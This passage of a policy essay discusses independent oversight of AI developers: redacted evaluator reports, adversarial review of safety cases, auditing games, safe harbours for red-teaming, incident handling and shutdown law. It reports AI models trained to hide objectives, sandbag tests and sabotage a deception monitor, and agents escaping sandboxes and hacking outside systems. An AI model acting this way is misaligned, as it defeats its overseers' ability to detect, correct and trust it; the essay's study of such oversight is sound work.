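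Anthropic probably didn't use its redaction right to hide the main finding, since it left in conclusions that were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower AI development. But it may have hidden how strong the finding was. The redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, a reprint of an Associated Press report.

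The missing evidence isn't necessarily alarming, because Anthropic would want to keep a successful training method from its rivals whether or not the method was dangerous. The redaction is slight evidence that the speed-up is real, since rivals would learn less from methods that didn't work.

The same kind of right had a much smaller effect in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. When METR published the report, it explained that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. In its redaction statement, METR said the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Unlike readers of the November report, readers of this one could treat the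 published evidence as most of the basis for the verdict. Because reports can differ in this way, it is worth reading the redaction statement before the findings.

### What a company can leave out of its own report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

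METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR concluded that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration of R&D. The report's public sentence about the acceleration was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to that threshold.

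An outsider could discover this only by reading both versions. METR had done so once before, when Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. But a company can also leave evidence out from the start, leaving no redaction to review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 report, but the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. Evaluators should therefore have the right to comment on omissions as well as redactions.

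### The developers' case

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", worsening the risks METR worries about.

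This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because in a study of what makes AI research faster, the most informative evidence may be what would help a rival most. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and alone judged which details would help a competitor.

Evaluators could also leak information. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Developers have discussed having their own staff observe embedded teams, which would make leaks harder, but employees will speak less freely to an evaluator with a company observer in the room.

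The case against redaction also rests partly on safety. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own view. In her view, publishing the evidence lets developers learn from each other's safety work, brings in scientists who gain less from fast progress, and exposes evaluators who are careless or too friendly to developers.

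Both arguments can be right about different material. McCandlish's argument applies well to a training method that doubles the speed of research. It applies poorly to a record of how long staff took to act on an alert, because a rival can't use that to train a better model. A right to redact "any non-public information" covers both the method and the record, so an agreement should list the protected categories, as METR's October agreement with Anthropic does.

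### A judge for redactions

Even narrow categories of permitted redaction will produce disputes. METR may now publicly question a redaction by Anthropic without revealing the redacted text, which puts some pressure on the company. But if Anthropic insists, the passage stays out and readers can't tell who is right.

A neutral judge could read the passage in confidence and rule within a few days. The developer would have to show that the passage falls into an agreed category and that publishing it would cause a specific harm. The judge would then look for wording that keeps the meaning without revealing the secret. For example, if an evaluator wants to report that a named change to training cut the computing power needed by 40 percent, the public version could state that a single change to training cut it by between a quarter and a half, without naming the change.

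The judge would need technical knowledge, a secure place to read and no stake in any developer. A retired researcher without equity might qualify, with help from a lawyer who knows trade secret cases. Publishing a secret by mistake would be worse than withholding a passage by mistake, because the passage can still be published later. The judge could therefore favour the developer in close cases about training methods or security weaknesses, as long as each of these rulings expires after six months unless the developer renews its case.

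### Someone to check the auditors

Where no redacted version would be informative enough, a second team could examine the same confidential evidence and record its own estimate before reading the first team's conclusion. If METR and another evaluator had separately found no bottlenecks at Anthropic, the public would have more reason to believe the finding, and Anthropic would have revealed nothing more to its rivals. Disagreement between them would have shown readers how much the finding depended on judgement. The second team's review would roughly resemble Gujarat's repeat visits, but if the developer had selected the data for both teams, it could check only the first team's interpretation.

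Somebody has to appoint that team and act on what it finds. In 2002, the United States put the auditors of public companies under the supervision of a non-profit corporation that decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. California's planned register of AI auditors would cover part of the work of deciding who may carry out audits. A full overseer could also run the list of evaluators, the payment pool and the panel of redaction judges, so that developers would have no say in them.

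The overseer could also test auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For an AI audit, the overseer could arrange with one or two of the developer's staff to plant a harmless fault, such as an alert that nobody escalated, among the records from which the auditor will draw a sample. One missed fault would prove little, since the sample might not have included it. An auditor who missed most of the planted faults over several years would have to explain why, and the overseer could compare auditors' results before assigning the next audit.

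## Appointing reviewers to look for what is wrong

An auditor checks a developer's claim against a standard, and has done the job properly even if the claim turns out to be true. An adversarial reviewer tries to show that the claim is false, and the overseer judges the reviewer by the flaws they find. An audit is only as demanding as its standard. Illinois's SB 315 requires an auditor to check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but a company can faithfully follow a framework that overlooks the main danger. An adversarial reviewer would look for flaws in the framework itself.

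### Attacking a safety case

Such a review usually examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) traces the method to the aerospace, nuclear and car industries and notes its growing role in the safety policies of leading AI developers.

Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent work unattended at night. Its safety case has four parts:

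- **Claim:** the agent can work overnight without causing serious harm.
- **Premise:** to cause serious harm, the agent would have to leave its assigned folder without the monitor noticing.
- **Evidence:** the agent never left its folder in 400 test runs, and the monitor caught 48 of 50 breaches that staff staged.
- **Final step:** the agent stays in its folder, and the monitor would catch it if it didn't, so the claim is true.

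A reviewer attacks the premise by looking for a way to cause serious harm inside the folder. If the folder holds the program that calculates customers' bills, one bad edit could send out thousands of wrong bills by morning. A single plausible example disproves the premise, however well the agent did in the tests.

The reviewer challenges the evidence by asking whether an unsafe agent would have produced the same results. It might have done so if the test server contained no stray passwords to misuse, or if the agent recognised that it was being tested. The people who built the monitor also staged the breaches, so they may have chosen the kinds it catches.

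The reviewer attacks the final step by accepting the premise and the evidence and asking whether the claim follows. Under the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, 400 clean runs show only that the breach rate is probably below 0.75 percent. If the company starts 2,000 runs a night, there could still be 15 breaches a night. A monitor that misses 2 in 50 would miss about four a week, so the claim could be false even if every test result is accurate.

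### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. To do so, a model would need both situational awareness (a basic grasp of its own circumstances) and stealth equal to that of the best humans, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

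In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the task for three months.

The reviewers challenged the premise about stealth with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop one harmful change, so nobody had to hide anything. A model that wanted to do such damage could submit the same kind of change and let it pass for a mistake. Only the CrowdStrike example fully supports their argument, because they defined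 severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion.

The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show expert stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim DeepMind needed, which was that Gemini lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could.

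The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. In one, they argued that testing a finished product is never enough for a system that could cause severe harm, and that the developer must also show that its working methods and organisation are sound. Aviation and nuclear regulators already expect this.

The review may have held the safety case to a stricter standard than DeepMind intended it to meet. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. They had little contact with DeepMind, so unpublished documents might answer some of their objections, such as that the safety case does not describe how staff would supervise the model. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an argument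 explicit enough to criticize.

### Recording objections and leaving them open

Safety engineers call an objection that could undermine a safety case a defeater. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) divides each one into what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies and why it matters. A reviewer who can't supply all three probably has a worry that needs more work. The record for the overnight agent might look like this:

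| What is wrong | Where | Why it matters | Company's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can corrupt bills inside its folder | Premise | Serious harm is possible without a breach | A person must now approve every change to billing code | Answered, after the reviewer tried and failed to bypass the approval |
| The test server held no stray passwords | Evidence | The agent had no chance to misuse one | Staff will repeat the tests with planted passwords | Open until the results arrive |
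| 2,000 runs a night allow 15 breaches | Final step | The monitor would miss about four a week | The company will start with 100 runs a night | Open, because the tests still allow about one missed breach every five weeks |

The reviewer should decide when an objection counts as answered. If the company decides, it can mark awkward objections as answered before anyone else reads them.

There is disagreement about how much an open objection should count. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's argument to write a new safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp. It lists the objections to that case, known as defeaters, leaves some open, and warns readers not to treat an open one as evidence that the case will fail. It adds that many would defeat an argument based only on what the model can't do, but are less serious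 for RobotCorp, whose case relies heavily on controls around the model.

Barrett and colleagues want a stricter rule for safety-critical systems, under which someone must have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk that each remaining defeater represents. DeepMind had listed defeaters of its own but neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The stricter rule is better for a deployment decision, because a board can't weigh an objection if nobody has estimated its risk or taken responsibility for accepting it.

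### Keeping a dissent in the reviewer's own words

If a reviewer still disagrees after the company has answered, they then write a dissent report. One or two pages are enough to state which objection remains, why the company's answer doesn't resolve it, and what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.

The decision-maker should receive this report unedited. A manager who wants the release to go ahead could change "the tests allow four undetected breaches a week" to "reviewers suggested further testing", which is true but omits the reason to wait. The product team can attach a reply but not change the dissent. Reviewers should also write down their own assessments before discussing them as a group, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, the most confident member may talk the others out of an objection before they record it.

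Anthropic has partly done this. It published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) together with an internal review and an independent review by METR. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote the internal review, and METR received an unredacted draft of it. An outsider could therefore see what the internal critics had written before the company prepared their review for publication.

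### The auditing game of 2025

An overseer can test both reviewers and auditors by planting faults for them to find. When the fault is in a model, AI researchers call the test an auditing game.

The best-known example is by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. The model's hidden objective was to give whatever answer such a program would score highly, even if a person would find it odd. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model and describe the training in three stages:

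1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places.
2. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases. The researchers held back five, to see whether it would also act on biases that it had only read about.
3. A last round of training taught it to keep the objective secret when questioned.

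According to the documents, reward models gave very low scores to any answer that admitted such flaws in training, so hiding the objective was part of pursuing it. In the rebuilt version, the model also exploited the five biases the researchers had held back, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four human teams then investigated the original model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. The fourth, which had only API access, without the weights or training data, did not. One such team is too few to show how much of the difference came from access rather than skill or luck.

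Researchers can replay the game with AI agents, but not with the same people, who now know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with tools to study the model's internals and search its training data found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. It often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.

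### Harder and easier games

The 2025 game had only one model, and that model did have something wrong with it, so a team lost nothing by being too suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that were not sandbagging. A red team built five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and the other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

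The reviewers spent 160 working hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, still slightly worse than chance. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but non-sandbagging models sometimes improved too, so this training is better for removing sandbagging than for proving it occurred.

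*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., January 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. The test used five versions of Claude, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur changed it so that it no longer looked for deception. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the models, and he classified all five correctly.

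The AI agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left the evidence against the other two out of its overall report, and their average scores looked much like those of the innocent models. The researcher caught those two by reading the worst transcripts himself. A summary can therefore omit a warning even when nobody intends to hide it. The game was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage.

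*AuditBench* shows that a reviewer's success depends heavily on how the fault was planted. It contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in four different ways. An AI investigator allowed ten guesses per model succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58 percent with the best additional tool. Averaged over the tools, its success rate was 51 percent for the planting method that was easiest to detect and 22 percent for the hardest. A reviewer's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who planted the faults and how.

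### What a planted fault can't prove

Suppose a review team finds 8 of 10 planted faults, along with 12 that nobody planted. If unplanted faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 15 and three remain. If they are half as easy to find, there were about 30 and 18 remain. The team's results would be the same in both cases. The team's 80 percent success rate on planted faults is also uncertain, because with only ten of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

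Natural faults could be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through a short, narrow round of training, which *AuditBench* warns may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops diffusely. But Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed this behaviour by itself might show it in its chain of thought.

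A model might also behave better if it can tell it is being audited. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well audit transcripts pass for real use. The "realism win rate" was 4.6 percent for ordinary audits and rose to 32.8 percent when the auditing agent had real codebases and instructions. The models tested did not cheat significantly more in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but not about more cautious ones.

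Planted faults are therefore better for identifying weak reviewers than for certifying good ones. A team that misses most of them is unlikely to do well on subtle natural faults, but a team that finds them all may still miss kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. Copying faults from real incidents would make the test more informative, as would mixing them into routine work so that reviewers don't search harder than usual.

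### Reviewers nobody invited

Appointed reviewers see only the systems they are asked to examine. Outside researchers can test any released model, but the terms of service often forbid the tests that matter most. Developers have good reason to ban customers from seeking dangerous answers, but the same ban covers researchers who seek them in order to report the weakness.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. American laws against computer intrusion and against circumventing copy protection could also expose researchers to lawsuits. In response, some researchers studied milder problems or shared serious findings only with friends. This account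 comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others never started such research.

The proposal asks developers for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies would approve researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal a suspension through an independent process. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Companies cannot promise immunity from criminal law, so governments would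 have to address criminal liability.

An open letter that accompanied the paper asked companies for the same basic protections and for fairer access to their models. ARVA, a non-profit that tracks flaws in AI systems, supported the letter, and one of its members helped write it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and other co-authors, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and called for every major developer to run a disclosure programme covering more than security. It also proposed a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects. Such a system matters because a weakness in one company's model often exists in others, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

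AI developers have only partly adopted safe harbours. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. OpenAI also runs a bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. It covers security, safety problems and other unexpected behaviour, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Adoption is voluntary, so researchers still have to check whether the company they want to test has adopted it.

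### Theatre, endless criticism and help for attackers

Sceptics can reasonably say that a company will hire critics and release the model whatever they find. The DeepMind review appeared about ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, too late to affect the release. An overseer can check whether reviews change anything by comparing the safety case before and after each one. If reviewers raised 40 objections over several releases and the company never narrowed a claim, added a safeguard or delayed anything, either the objections were trivial or the company ignored them. Planted faults help to distinguish these cases, because if reviewers report a serious planted fault and the company leaves it in place, it can't claim that the objection was trivial.

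Developers have the opposite worry, that a critic can always think of another objection. Judging reviewers by the number of flaws they find makes this worse, so the overseer should weigh flaws by seriousness and give no credit for padding. In the method Barrett and colleagues use, review ends when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Review also needs a deadline in practice, after which any remaining objections go to the decision-maker marked as unresolved. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on their first round, which six people working full-time could finish in about three weeks if the work divides evenly. They noted that closer contact would have let them reject the safety case early and ask for the missing documents, saving both sides effort.

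Publishing a flaw can help attackers, especially if the developer hasn't fixed it. But attackers are already looking for flaws, and terms of service deter them less than they deter a university researcher who needs to keep their account. A confidential period gives the developer time to fix the flaw, and the first public report can describe the kind of flaw and its severity without including a working method. Ninety days may be too short when the fix requires retraining a model, and no fix reaches copies that people have already downloaded. An outside body could extend the period in such cases. If the developer could extend it alone, it could keep an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely.

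## Making a report lead to a decision

An incident report, a whistleblower's file, an audit finding or a reviewer's dissent changes nothing unless someone with the power to act reads it and acts. In one well-documented case, a correct warning arrived in time to stop the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, but the launch went ahead and the shuttle was lost.

### The night before the Challenger launch

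On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. The worst leak past a seal so far had come on the coldest launch, at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was below freezing. The engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F.

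NASA managers on the conference call objected strongly. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour, and one of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". Four managers then reversed the advice without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who gave final approval didn't know about the engineers' objections. NASA managers below them had heard the warning and treated it as settled. The engineers also felt that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally the contractor had to prove it was safe. Their data on how the seals behaved in the cold was incomplete, so they couldn't prove in one evening that the launch was unsafe.

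NASA had known about the seals for years. In July 1985 it placed a formal constraint on launches because of them, then waived it for every later flight. Five days before the accident, its tracking system listed the problem as closed, which a manager later called a mistake. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that they and the engineers had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal. If she is right, braver engineers might not have been enough to prevent the accident. NASA also needed a rule that an unresolved objection stops the launch and goes to the person with final authority.

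### Why a report may change nothing

The office that receives a report on an AI system may have no authority over the system. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports under SB 53, but it can't suspend a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the U.S. House bill that would also require audits, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend one. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the Secretary wouldn't have to act on an incident report. Only the licensed assessors of the very largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer an imminent risk to the government, and they would have to do so within 72 hours.

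Deadlines often apply only to the sender. SB 53 sets one for the developer's report but none for the state's review.

An office may also receive more reports than it can assess. Suppose it receives 60 reports a week, each takes four hours to assess, and its two analysts each have 30 hours a week for this work. They can assess 15 reports a week, so the backlog grows by 45 a week. If they take reports in order of arrival, one that arrives after ten weeks will wait another 30 weeks. Even an office that knows most reports are false alarms needs to read each one quickly first to find the few that can't wait.

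Finally, the recipient may depend on someone who would prefer no finding. The FAA supervisor who accepted Southwest Airlines' disclosure was too close to the airline. Dependence on politicians can have a similar effect. In 2022, the US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, not by statute, to investigate major computer intrusions. It dissolved the board in January 2025, while the board was investigating a Chinese breach of American telephone companies.

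### From receipt to closure

The table shows one way to handle a serious report, such as the borrowed-password case from the first section. The time limits are suggestions for a developer whose agent is still running.

| Step | Who acts, and by when | What they do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | A duty officer outside the product team, within four hours | Acknowledges the report and ranks it by possible harm and by whether the harm is continuing | The reporting software sends the original to a named director and the regulator |
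| Preservation of evidence | Security staff, within an hour of triage | Copy the logs, the transcript and the model version to storage that neither the agent nor the product team can change | The agent stays off, and the overseer counts missing records against the developer |
| Interim limits | The duty officer, the same day | Cancels the password and blocks the agent from the second server | The agent's permission to run expires after 24 hours |
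| Investigation | Someone who neither built nor approved the agent, within two weeks | Finds out how the agent got the password and whether other agents did the same | The limits stay, and the regulator appoints an outside investigator |
| Decision | The named director, within three days of the findings | Orders a fix, a withdrawal or a return to normal use, with written reasons | The limits stay, and the case goes to the full board |
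| Check on the fix | A tester from outside the team that made the fix, before the limits end and again a month later | Recreates the conditions and tries to make the fault happen again | The case stays open, and so do the limits |

If somebody misses a deadline, the agent stays restricted. This gives the product team a reason to press for a quick investigation, when it would otherwise gain from delay. The Challenger engineers faced the opposite rule, under which the launch would go ahead unless they won the argument.

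Interim limits should vary in severity because the officer has to act before knowing whether the report is true. Suppose suspending every copy of an agent for a day costs $200,000 and would prevent an incident that costs $20 million. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of the incident is above 1 percent ($200,000 divided by $20 million). Cancelling one password might cost $200, which is worth paying to prevent the same incident even if its chance is as small as 0.001 percent. An officer can therefore respond to weak evidence with a narrow limit, and keep a full suspension for stronger evidence or greater possible harm.

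The written reasons should state what the director read, which objections remain and what new evidence would change the decision. They should also name the director, because a collective committee decision leaves nobody to question later. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would have to include the conditions for lifting them, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer that says it has met those conditions.

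Companies under pressure are most likely to skip the last step. After OpenAI rebuilt its software service in July 2026, the agents had a new message board within a day of the tests resuming. A tester might have found the remaining gap beforehand by spending a day trying to pass a message between two sandboxes.

### Who can order a stop or a penalty

A developer can follow all six steps and still decide to keep a dangerous system running. Whether anyone can overrule that decision depends on where the developer operates.

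| Law or proposal | Who can halt a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for models on the EU market | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody; the law creates no such power | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody; the law creates no such power | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
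| FRONTIER Act, a House bill | The Secretary of Commerce | $10 million per violation of an order, for each day it continues |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not settled; Anthropic's policy framework recommends fines that rise with worldwide revenue |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which gives it the strongest powers of any regulator here. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

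A developer could argue that these powers don't let the Commission halt an unreleased research model, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face incident. Developers could also dispute what the Act requires. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the Commission's guidelines nor the code of practice binds companies or courts, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

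### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

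Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that SB 53 would class as catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

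The best argument for this high bar is Anthropic's experience. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic disabled access to both models. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, so outsiders couldn't judge the evidence behind it.

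The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". DW reported that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and that the department kept the power to restore the restrictions. An official with that power could use it to punish a company for its politics or favour a competitor. A judge would at least require evidence and let the company reply. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Bullock of LawAI, who criticised the draft for having a weaker shutdown power than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock accepted that this could make sense for someone who cares about safety but distrusts the executive branch.

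The case against the bar is that it might keep the government from acting until very late. A model that repeatedly broke into companies without causing great damage would be strong evidence that something was wrong, but Commerce would still have to show that a disaster was imminent, and the developer would hold most of the evidence for that. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, described a broader aim than the reported text. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said Commerce should be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards".

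The 72-hour deadline also allows more than 72 hours of delay after a danger is noticed. It starts when the evaluator finishes the assessment, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic предложила запретить властям США блокировать ИИ-модели без решения суда* (2026). An evaluator who sees the danger on 1 March but finishes on 29 March could wait until 1 April to report it. If the clock started when the evaluator first had good reason to suspect the danger, the report would be due by 4 March.

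Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this arrangement a conflict of interest. The fee rule would stop a developer from paying more for a good report, but an evaluator could still hope for another contract, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. In the same article, Anthropic calls the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

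Requiring a court order need not cause a long delay, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The high threshold is a more serious problem. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but it lets the Secretary act first, through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, but the department itself would hold the hearing. Courts could consider only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. A company could therefore wait up to 45 days for a court to hear any other challenge, which is a long time if the order is an act of political revenge.

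A better rule would let Commerce halt a model for about a week and require a judge's approval to extend the halt. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June lists a similar option for imminent risks, a temporary measure that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. The law could also set a lower threshold for narrower orders, such as cutting a test system off from the internet, because a mistaken order of that kind would harm the developer much less.

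Both bills would replace some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Cimino said Anthropic would revise its draft to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is reworking that bill to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so neither bill is likely to pass unchanged.

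### California's suit against OpenAI

California had no AI law that clearly covered the Hugging Face attack, so Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 126 days after the attack ended. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community that a court can order someone to end.

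The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", the Los Angeles Times reports.

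OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He added that OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

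Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its systems and secure its test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would come to $200,000 for each defendant. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. Even so, the order on monitoring and security would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

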